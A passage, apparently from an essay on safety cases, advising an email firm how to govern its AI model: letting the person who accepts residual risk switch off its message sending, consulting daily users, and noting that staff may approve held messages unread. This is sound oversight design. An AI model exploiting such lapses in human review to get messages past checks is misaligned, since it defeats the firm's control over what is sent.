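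The email firm should therefore give the person who accepts the remaining doubts the authority to turn off the assistant's ability to send messages. Employees who use the assistant daily should help write the case, since they may know about habits that developers don't, such as approving held messages without reading them. Writing a full case for every row would recreate the excess paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised, so the firm should write one only for the few risks that could do serious harm.
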